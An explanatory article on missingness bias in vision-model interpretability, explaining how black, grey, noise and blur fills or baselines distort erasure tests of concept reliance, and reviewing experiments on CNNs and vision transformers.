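# Missingness bias: how the way an image region is erased distorts tests of concept reliance

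## Erasing a region to test what a unit responds to

Missingness bias is a systematic change in a vision model's output caused by how part of an image was erased, rather than by the loss of what that part showed. It matters because researchers often want to know whether a model relies on a concept, such as a dog's snout, and the obvious test is to erase it and see how the output changes. Because every pixel in an image must have a value, they have to replace the snout with something else, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss.

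### Units, activations and descriptions

An image-recognition network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights set during training, and passes on the results. A unit is one neuron, channel or learned feature in the network. Its activation, written a(x), is the number it produces for an image x.

Most of the older work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), where a unit is typically a small filter that slides across the image and computes a response at every position. AlexNet, an early CNN described in detail in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), has 96 filters in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves in steps of four pixels. Later layers apply further filters to those responses, and pooling steps keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood,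 so deeper units respond to more complicated patterns over larger parts of the image. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category, and their outputs are the class scores. Researchers usually average a filter's responses over all positions to get one activation per unit.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a token (a list of numbers encoding the patch's content and position), and lets the tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. Because it takes a set of tokens, it can run with some of them left out. A CNN's input can't have a hole in it because, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a CNN needs an unbroken grid of pixels.

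Suppose a unit deep in one of these networks is labeled "dog snout" and activates strongly on a photo of a dog on a lawn. Is it responding to the snout or to something else in the photo?

Descriptions like this one are based on what accompanies high activation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowdworkers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit and asked them to name the common theme. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a method called Network Dissection in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, which replaces the crowdworkers with a calculation. The method marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 1 percent and compares them with a map of where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and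 the unit gets the label of the best-scoring concept. A unit labeled "airplane" scored only 9 percent, although a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy.

Newer systems write free-form descriptions. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. This repeats for ten rounds, with the language model using the scores so far to propose the next concept. The best-scoring phrase becomes the description. Whether such phrases fit the units is a separate question, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that earlier intervention methods mostly left it unchecked because they identified which inputs or neurons a model relies on without testing the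 wording of a description.

### Why a list of top images is weak evidence

The 60 images at the top of a unit's ranking are a tiny and unusual sample. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's units on 721,536 correctly classified images and compared several ways of scoring how selective a unit is. Some units that looked highly selective when judged by their top 60 images were poor detectors of the object they seemed to select for, because they missed many images that contained it, responded to many that did not, or did both.

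Even a perfect list of top images may not show what a unit responds to, because things in photographs often appear together. Snouts come with eyes, ears and fur, and dogs are often on grass. If every top image shows a snout, nearly every one shows a dog's eyes too, so you can't tell from the list whether the unit responds to snouts, eyes or whole faces. Concept reliance is the degree to which a response depends on the concept being present, and a ranking can't measure it because it shows only which concepts occur alongside the response.

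Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether seeing images that strongly activate a unit helps people predict how it responds when part of an image is covered. Participants saw nine such images, then two copies of another, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. They had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were right 60 percent of the time without reference images and about 67 percent with them, including when the references were real photographs. Participants with reference images did only slightly better than a simple rule of picking the copy whose main object was less covered, which gave 63 percent. The correct answers came from the network's responses to images with a flat-coloured square on them, so participants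 may have made some of their errors because they failed to predict the effect of the square itself.

A removal test checks directly what a unit responds to, because it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the photo alone. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the test as a comparison of the unit's activation with the concept present and with it absent, while the context of the image stays fixed. If the activation collapses when the snout is removed but the rest of the dog, the lawn and the light stay the same, co-occurrence cannot explain the unit's response.

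Erasing part of an image is easy to confuse with another test, which removes units from the network instead. Bau and colleagues set the output of chosen units to zero and measured the change in classification accuracy. When they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. This test shows how the rest of the network uses a unit, while erasing part of the image shows how the unit responds to the image. Only erasing part of the image requires a choice of what to put in place of the missing pixels.

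### From grey squares to "missingness"

Simplifying a picture to see which parts matter is older than deep learning. Zhou and colleagues cite Tanaka's work from the 1990s, which used the procedure to study cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. For deep networks, the standard early example is from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photo and recorded, at each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the total activation of one strongly responding unit in the top convolutional layer. In a photo of a Pomeranian, both the unit's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered but a ball still in view, the network classified the photo as "tennis ball".

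In the first of their other two photos, a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the second, which showed several objects, the unit responded to human faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. A class score combines many units, so it can react quite differently from a single unit to the same grey square. Most measurements of missingness bias concern class scores, and the size or direction of the bias may not be the same for a single unit.

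Zhou and colleagues tested units systematically by covering each photo with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels at about 5,000 positions and mapping how much each unit's activation changed at each position. By this measure, units in the last pooling layer of their scene-recognition network responded to an area about 72 pixels across, though the network's connections would allow 195.

The result is one kind of attribution map, a score for each pixel or region that says how much it is supposed to matter to an output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed a map without erasure, using the gradient, which is how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This takes a single backward pass through the network and needs no replacement pixels. But many later methods compare the image with a version in which features are absent,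 so they need something to put in their place.

The word "missingness" entered this literature as a formal term. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) uses it to name the requirement that a feature absent from the input receive no credit for the output. The mathematics behind this requirement comes from cooperative game theory, where absence is well defined because the game has a value whether or not a given player is in the coalition. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses a medical example to explain why this does not transfer to trained models. Missing features are often represented by zero, but a blood sugar reading of zero is fatal, and a model that has learned this will treat the "missing" value as an emergency.

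Erasing pixels has the same problem. The researcher chooses a mask, which maps the pixels to erase and keep, and a fill, which replaces the erased pixels. (Papers also call the fill a baseline, a reference or an imputation.) Black is a popular fill and is close to harmless in some images. Hesse and colleagues note that earlier work could equate black pixels with absence in pictures of handwritten digits. In a natural photo, however, black pixels can mean something. On the lawn, they might be a shadow or a dog's nose.

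### Two parts of one measured fall

The difficulty can be put as a line of arithmetic. Let x be the photo of the dog on the lawn and x′ the same photo with the snout erased and filled. Let x* be a natural image of the same scene without the concept. Adding and subtracting a(x*) gives

a(x) − a(x′) = [a(x) − a(x*)] + [a(x*) − a(x′)]

The left-hand side is the drop that the experimenter measures. On the right, a(x) − a(x*) is the effect of the missing concept, which the experimenter wanted to know. The remainder, a(x*) − a(x′), is the artifact, the difference between the unit's response to a scene that really has no snout and its response to a scene with a patch of fill where the snout was.

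The artifact can be positive or negative. Suppose the unit's activation on the original photo is 10. If it would be 9 on the natural snoutless scene but is 4 on the erased photo, the measured fall is 6, of which the snout accounts for 1 and the artifact for 5. The unit barely relies on snouts, but the test makes it appear to. Now suppose the activation would be 3 on the natural scene but is 9 on the erased photo, because the fill is a dark blob and the unit responds to dark blobs in the middle of a furry face. The measured fall is 1, the sum of a concept effect of 7 and an artifact of −6, so a unit that depends heavily on snouts appears to ignore them.

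A fill can have an effect of its own, partly because an image with a flat rectangle in it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, so training has not pushed the network towards sensible outputs for it. The network may also treat the fill as content, in which case its hard edges and uniform colour count as evidence for something. Jain and colleagues, who named missingness bias, found that blacking out patches pushed a CNN's predictions towards unrelated classes such as crossword puzzles.

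The bias is especially clear when the concept stays in the image. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, took a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor" and blacked out regions unrelated to the tumour. The prediction flipped to "healthy". All the evidence for the diagnosis was still visible, so the natural explanation for the flip is the blacking out itself. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), also a study of medical data, rejects erasure tests as a measure of an attribution map's quality for the same reason, because a drop in the classifier's confidence might come from the off-distribution fill rather than from the loss of the pixels underneath.

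Both of those results concern class scores. Hesse and colleagues report relevant figures for single units, although they collected them to show that the presence of a concept can suppress some units. For example, a unit that responds to Border Collies becomes less active when features of a Leonberger, another breed, appear. For each unit in the last layer of VGG19, a CNN, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a small square patch into a random corner. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch, a drop of about 10%. It rose to 3.88 with the kind of patch that most excites the unit and fell to 0.94 with the kind that least excites it.

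The patches were the same size, and the random ones had comparable hard edges, so the edges alone seem to reduce these units' activation only slightly. The content of the patch changed their activation a lot, in both directions. These were extreme patches, chosen for their effect on the unit, and an ordinary fill should have less effect. Still, the snout unit's activation could drop because the fill resembles something that suppresses the unit, such as the muzzle of a different breed, and the experimenter could not tell this from the drop alone.

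### The image nobody has

x* is never available, because the camera recorded the scene only with the snout in it. If it were, anyone could compute a(x) − a(x*) directly, and it would not matter how the snout is erased.

There is also no single x* to look for. The dog could have turned its head away, a ball could be hiding the snout, or there could be no dog, only lawn. All of these are natural images of roughly the same scene without a visible snout, and the unit could respond differently to each. Turning the head also hides the eyes, and taking out the dog also removes the fur, ears and legs. An image that isolated the snout exactly, with an otherwise identical dog that has no snout, would hardly be a natural image. The size of "the effect of the snout" therefore depends on which alternative the experimenter has in mind, and two people with different alternatives can get different answers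 without either having made a mistake. Hesse and colleagues concede that, under their own definition, the ideal comparison can only be approximated in images, because removing a concept means filling the region with other content, which may bring in new concepts. They add that they did not find this to affect their results.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used a generative model to remove the described object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. For two units, labelled "volcano" and "steam train", the activation dropped to nearly zero once the object was gone, supporting those labels. In other cases the model failed to remove the object or left visible traces of the edit. When the activation then stayed high or changed unexpectedly, they could not tell whether the description or the edit was at fault.

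## Flat colours, noise and blur: what the network receives in place of the region

Since nobody has the natural photo without the snout, researchers build a substitute. Most of them use the same equation:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

Here x is the original photo, m is the mask and b is the fill, an image the same size as x. The mask is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for erased ones, so kept pixels retain their values and erased pixels take their values from the fill. Some papers reverse the mask values. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for the pixels to replace.

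Masks can also erase pixels partially. In *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) smooth their masks so that pixels fade almost completely at the centre of a region and barely at its edge. This softens the border but leaves some of the original content visible there.

The equation works with any b. The usual choices are a flat colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the photo, and each adds something to the image or leaves something in it.

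### A patch and an edge filter

In an image that is a single row of pixels, a filter with the weights [−1, 0, 1] subtracts the brightness of each pixel's left neighbour from that of its right neighbour. If every pixel has a brightness of 0.6, the response is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 everywhere. We then replace the three middle pixels.

| Fill | Pixels | Filter response at the seven inner pixels |
|---|---|---|
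| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Black | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| Grey | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, −0.15, −0.15, 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0 |
| Noise | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3, 0.2, 0 |

The erased pixels looked like their surroundings, so any nonzero response comes from the fill. The filter responds to a flat colour only at the patch's borders, and the response equals the contrast between the patch and its surroundings. Black has four times the contrast of this grey, so its response is four times as large. With noise, the filter also responds inside the patch.

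Most networks set negative responses to zero before passing them on, so the positive and negative responses to a flat patch don't cancel as they would if the network averaged them. Later layers can then combine the remaining positive responses into corners and rectangles.

### Black, and why zero is not neutral

Black is the most convenient fill. With b = 0 the equation becomes m·x, and because zero times any weight is zero, the erased pixels seem to add nothing to the network's sums. Jain and colleagues attribute black's popularity to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. They object that the choice is still arbitrary if the model has bias terms or if the mask covers only part of the image.

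A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Suppose a unit takes three neighbouring pixels as input, gives each a weight of −1, adds a bias of 1 and outputs zero if the total is negative. On a lawn with a brightness of 0.6, the total is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the output is 0. Black pixels have a brightness of 0, so filling the region with black raises the output to 1, the highest value this darkness detector can reach.

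Zero does not stand for the same colour in every network, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and made a second network, changing only the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images, but zero was black for the first and white for the second. Attribution maps that used zero as their reference therefore differed between the networks, while maps that used the darkest pixel value agreed. That fix worked only for a uniform shift. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a chequered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in those maps too.

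Ordinary image software makes a similar shift through normalisation, which usually subtracts the average colour of the training images and divides by their spread before the first layer. A pixel set to zero after this step therefore has the average colour. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, that is a mid-grey with red, green and blue values of 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Pihlgren and Främling multiply the normalised image by the mask, so their erased pixels fade to this grey. The same multiplication before normalisation would fade them to black. If a paper reports only a "zero fill", the erased region could be either colour.

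A black fill also cannot erase something that is already black. If the dog has a black nose, filling the nose with black changes nothing, so the unit's activation stays the same however much the unit relies on noses. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) warn of the same problem in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, where they discuss images with black backgrounds. In these images, a zero fill may not change the output at all.

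The signal a black patch adds depends on what surrounds it. The patch has strong borders on a sunlit lawn and almost none on black fur. If a researcher compares two concepts by blacking them out, part of the difference may come from how bright their surroundings are.

### Grey, white and random colours

Filling the region with the dataset mean creates weaker borders on average than filling it with black, because no other single colour has a smaller average squared difference from the training pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, says the mean lies on or near the range of real data but can still be highly atypical. A grey rectangle has the average colour of a photo but none of its texture, and a unit that responds to walls or overcast sky might also respond to it. Grey also barely changes a grey elephant or a stretch of road, just as black barely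 changes dark regions.

Some evidence suggests that flat grey distracts a classifier less than texture does. *OASIC* (2026), a study of recognition under occlusion, maps where a classifier's attention falls. With grey patches, attention stayed fairly stable on the visible parts of the object, but with patches of vegetation or rubble it often shifted to the covered region. These maps describe the whole classifier, so a single unit that detects smooth surfaces could still react more to the grey.

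A white fill has the same problems as a black one, but with bright objects and bright surroundings. Tokas and colleagues offer both fills, so a dark concept has at least one that contrasts with it.

The case for filling the region with a random colour rests on averaging over many images, because the colour is not neutral in any one of them. If each image gets a different colour, the test won't miss reliance on the same colour in every image. But every fill is still a flat patch with a border, so averaging over colours can't remove the effect of the flatness or the border. The result for a single image also depends on which colour was drawn.

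### Noise

Noise gives each erased pixel its own random value. Tokas and colleagues include it because a perfectly flat patch is unlike any real surface. Even a plain wall varies somewhat in a photo because of its texture and the camera's sensor.

Independent random pixels are also unnatural, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out. Noise therefore contains a lot of high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, and filters for edges and fine texture respond to it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that uniform noise is no more meaningful a reference than black, because the network has seen neither in training.

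In some experiments, "noise" means replacing the pixels with random values, which destroys the content. In others, it means adding random values to the original pixels, which leaves the snout visible if the added values are small.

The distribution of the noise also matters. Tokas and colleagues draw values from a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, and clip them to the valid range. Half of the draws are negative and become 0, so the patch is close to black with faint speckles. They also offer a blurred version, which they describe as free of content and plausible in a photograph. But the blur averages thousands of independent pixels, leaving an almost uniform, nearly black patch that should behave much like the black fill it was meant to improve on.

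### Blur

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, came to blur because flat colours and noise caused trouble in a method that searches for the best mask. Zeiler and Fergus had slid a square of fixed size across the photo. Fong and Vedaldi instead wanted the smallest region, of any shape, whose deletion makes a classifier lose the object. They started with a circular mask and adjusted it over 300 steps to make this quantity as small as possible:

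λ·Σ(1 − m) + F(x′)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask erases, λ is the penalty for erasing a pixel, and F(x′) is the probability of the original class after erasure. A good mask lowers this probability while erasing little of the image.

A search like this can find masks that fool the network without deleting the object. In one photo of a pole, a mask with a flat fill left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi argue that flat colours and noise produce such artifacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. They wanted deletion to resemble a plausible imaging effect, and a blurred region looks roughly like one that is out of focus.

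Blur was only part of their solution, because a mask optimised for flat colour, noise and blur together still had swirls along the rim of a cup. They also computed the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, penalised irregular structure, and randomly shifted the mask and image against each other by a few pixels during the search. To check the masks learned with blur, they simplified them and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photos with all three fills. The class probability fell quickly with each fill, which suggests that the masks had found important regions and not just places where blur happened to disrupt the network's prediction.

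Erasing a region can also raise the score. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box around a truck's back bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper may have counted as evidence against "truck", or the altered region may have counted as evidence for it. The two scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The main weakness of blur is that it leaves much of the original content in place. Suppose a dark nose three pixels wide, with a brightness of 0.1, sits in fur with a brightness of 0.6. If each pixel becomes the average of the five pixels centred on it, all three nose pixels become 0.3. The outline is no longer sharp, but a dark spot remains in the middle of the face. Averaging over nine pixels gives 0.43, which is closer to the fur but still darker. The blur therefore has to be wide compared with the object, and one fixed width will erase small concepts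 more thoroughly than large ones.

Tokas and colleagues blur with a width of 20 pixels and note that a region's average colour typically changes little. They add that content from just outside the mask can bleed in, because they blur the whole photo before cutting out the patch. If a unit detects a brown blob in a furry face, blurring the snout may hardly change its response, and the test would then understate its reliance on the snout. If the unit depends on whiskers or nostrils, blur should remove more of the detail it responds to.

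Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, try to limit this leak. They search for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a network's output, and fill the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photo. They warp, recolour and partly cut out the distorted copy to stop the search from relying on colours and weak textures that survive the blur. They keep some blur because it preserves the scene's layout and reduces the artifacts that appear when large regions vanish. But the layout is also information, so the mixture removes less of the original content in order to keep the image more natural.

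Tokas and colleagues also use a fill that replaces each colour with its complement but keeps edges, texture and shape, which is roughly the opposite of what blur does. Comparing the two fills could help separate a unit's reliance on colour from its reliance on detail, except for black, white or grey objects, which have no hue to change.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

The choice of fill also affects methods that never paste a patch into a photo. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the photo with a complete replacement image called the baseline. The method fades the baseline into the photo in small steps and computes the gradient at each one. For pixel i, the score is

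IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output, b is the baseline and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photo). The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is how far the pixel has moved from its baseline value. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-pixel example to show why the gradient at the photo is not enough. The output equals the pixel's value x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the pixel appears not to matter, although the output would be 0 if the pixel were 0. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1, which accounts for the whole change in output. With a baseline of 1, the score is 0, because the output is already 1 there. Both scores are correct, because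 each measures the change from a different baseline.

For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image and advise checking that the baseline's score is near zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls this condition basic missingness. It also defines a stricter condition, semantic missingness, which requires a plausible baseline image close to the original. The near-zero check is easy to pass in a network with 1,000 classes, because the class probabilities add up to 1 and most are tiny for any image. A black image that the network confidently assigned to an unrelated class would still pass the check for "dog".

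*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares baselines on Inception V4, a CNN trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for a black pixel. Changing the baseline to another flat colour moves the blind spot to that colour. The article then examines several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel as far as possible from its value in the photo. It has no blind spot of this kind, but it contains a lot of information about the photo, so it is a poor stand-in for absence.
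- A blurred baseline gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours, and less to smooth areas.
- A baseline of uniform noise can match some pixels by chance and give them no credit, which leaves random gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photo's own pixels comes closer to uniform noise as its spread grows, and also benefits from averaging.

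*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, which averages the scores obtained using training images as baselines. With this method, no single colour is automatically scored as unimportant, and the maps can highlight black pixels that a black baseline misses. However, the scores need more samples to settle, and the intermediate images are still unnatural because they are one photo faded into another. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ends without naming a best baseline.

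These comparisons all use class outputs. The formula would work equally well with a unit's activation as F, and by completeness the scores would then add up to a(x) − a(b). If the unit responds to black, a black baseline would lower that total, and some of the pixels that activate the unit could receive little or negative credit.

### Fills chosen for a particular network

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people and models both interpret images through pixel values, for which zero is the implicit starting point. They acknowledge that an object detector given a completely black image still outputs boxes and class scores, so they treat those outputs as the reference and explain only how the photo's outputs differ from them. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but a black image still has content, and the experiment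 by Kindermans and colleagues shows that zero depends on how the software encodes the image.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether fills carry information by giving a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, images made entirely of fill. For most fills, the network confidently predicted a class. If the fills carried no information, its scores should have been almost equal across classes.

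They then compared eleven fills, including flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill replaced more of the photo. They measured how off-distribution the altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest training example. The fills that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. The shape of the region and its borders matter too, so this comparison doesn't give a fixed ranking of fills for every test.

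Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network. They optimise an image until the activations in the layer just before the class scores are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural images. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports their argument that what counts as empty depends on the model. On their two measures, these fills achieved a better trade-off than the standard ones. But each fill is designed to be empty only as a complete image and only for the network's last layers. A piece of it pasted over a snout still has a border, and a unit in an earlier layer may respond strongly to it. To apply the idea to a single unit, a researcher would have to optimise the fill for that unit and test it inside a photo.

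*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference in terms of the network's predictions, which avoids having to choose reference pixels. This suits a method that computes gradients along a path, but an erasure test still needs pixels to fill the erased region.

Tokas and colleagues choose from the same seven fills for each photo. They measure how each fill changes the image's representation in SigLIP, a separate model that links images with text. They keep the fill whose change points most nearly in the direction of the concept, reasoning that it has removed the concept and little else. This rules out obviously poor fills, such as black on a black nose, which hardly changes the image. However, a fill that works well in SigLIP may still activate a unit in the network under test. They also computed the ground truth for their concept scores by blacking out the concept, so comparing the scores with it cannot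 reveal errors that black itself introduces.

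## How far blacked-out patches shift a convolutional network's predictions

In 2022, Jain and colleagues measured how much these fills change a trained CNN's predictions. They erased patches from thousands of photos, including patches that hardly mattered to the subject, and recorded which class the network predicted.

### Blacking out patches in 10,000 photos

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 photos, every fifth one in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers keep out of training. They divided each photo into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the patches, and recorded how ResNet-50's predictions changed. They had trained this network themselves, varying the training photos only by cropping and mirroring, so it had never seen photos with erased regions.

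The patches were blacked out in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. A patch's salience was its average value in a ResNet-50 attribution map. Salience is only a rough guide to importance, but salient patches tend to lie on the main object and less salient ones in the background. If blacking out a patch only removed information, starting with the background should change few predictions.

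Before any patches were erased, the predictions were spread roughly evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With half the patches blacked out at random, they were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photo covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask. For one photo of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing.

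The convolutional network's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. A vision transformer that skipped the same patches mostly kept its original predictions, so the photos still contained enough information to classify them.

If a dog's head is missing, a network might reasonably switch to another breed, so a changed prediction is not always a sign of bias. Jain and colleagues therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, to check how closely each new label was related to the old one. Two dog breeds are much closer together in this hierarchy than a dog and a crossword. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

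*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked photos that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes. These errors are harder to trace to the fill than a prediction like "crossword puzzle". If the model predicts a different breed of dog, a researcher may conclude that the erased region held the distinguishing feature.

### Measuring the skew

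Jain and colleagues summarised the pile-up using entropy, which is highest when predictions are spread evenly over all classes and zero when every image gets the same label. Sridhar and colleagues use a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class frequencies on erased and clean images:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln[q(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class c, q(c) is the share of erased images that it assigns to that class, and the sum runs over all classes. The result is zero if the two shares match for every class, and grows as they differ more.

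Suppose a network knows only two classes, "dog" and "crossword puzzle", and assigns 50 of 100 clean images to each. After erasure, it labels 10 images "dog" and 90 "crossword puzzle". The bias is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

If erasure had shifted the split only to 40 and 60, the bias would be 0.020. In the original example, the KL divergence also equals the drop in entropy, from 0.693 to 0.325. The two are always equal when the clean predictions are spread evenly, as they roughly are on ImageNet.

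The measure can miss errors because it compares totals, not individual images. If erasure made the network label all 50 dogs as crosswords and all 50 crosswords as dogs, every label would be wrong but the measured bias would still be zero. Counting changed predictions as well helps catch such errors.

The definition can also count some real effects as bias. It assumes that random erasure should not favour any class, but the network may recognise a partly erased image more easily if it identifies the class by texture than if it relies on a single small object. That could explain a mild shift in how often each class is predicted, but it is unlikely to explain a large shift towards crosswords.

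Neither entropy nor KL divergence measures the size of the artifact in a single image. If erasing a snout lowers a unit's activation by 6, for example, a researcher cannot correct for the artifact by subtracting a KL divergence of 0.368 from that drop.

### Other fills, patch shapes and networks

Jain and colleagues got results similar to those for black patches when they filled the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but this may be partly because blur left some of the content in place. They could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photo showed.

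They also varied the size of the patches from 14 to 56 pixels across. The bias appeared at every size but was smaller for very large patches. It also appeared when they erased superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels, so it does not depend on a regular grid of squares. Three other CNN designs showed the same pattern, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small pixel changes chosen to fool a network).

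Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the patch experiment on more networks. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of the image erased and reported the area under the curve, which would be 1 if a network stayed perfectly accurate throughout. For ResNet-50 with black 16-pixel patches, the area was 0.582 when the least salient patches were erased first, 0.340 when the most salient were erased first, and 0.181 when the order was random.

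Random erasure thus did more damage than erasing the most important patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches resemble a maze or crossword, while salient patches tend to form one connected area. With superpixels from a method called quickshift, erasing the most salient regions first did more damage, as expected (0.124, compared with 0.395 for random order). Someone testing whether a network relies on a snout usually erases one compact region, so the results for scattered squares probably overstate the bias in that test.

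How far the predictions shift also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Some training recipes cover parts of the training photos with grey to make the network more robust. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for random 16-pixel patches in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments.

| Network | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.115 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 |
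| ResNet-50, plain training | 0.181 | 0.240 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.288 |
| EfficientNet, grey regions in training | 0.252 | 0.661 |
| MobileNet-v3, grey regions in training | 0.272 | 0.621 |
| ResNet-50, grey regions in training | 0.651 | 0.723 |

Grey patches shifted predictions less than black ones for every network. For EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, the grey used in training shifted predictions only a little, but black shifted them much more. The two versions of ResNet-50 gave very different results despite having the same architecture, so a measurement on one network may not hold for another with the same name.

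Newer CNNs can be much more robust to blacked-out patches. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) set random 16-pixel patches to zero in 5,000 ImageNet photos. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.7 percent to 75.3 percent with a tenth of the patches blacked out, and to 2.4 percent with half blacked out. ConvNeXt-B, a more recent CNN, still reached 88.8 percent with half blacked out, but only 58.1 percent when the patches were 8 pixels across.

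*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports a similar result for RepLKNet, a CNN whose filters cover unusually large areas. The network stayed accurate when zeros replaced either foreground or background patches, and did better than a vision transformer on the foreground test. These comparisons do not separate the effects of a network's design and its training, and the two versions of ResNet-50 suggest that training could account for much of the difference.

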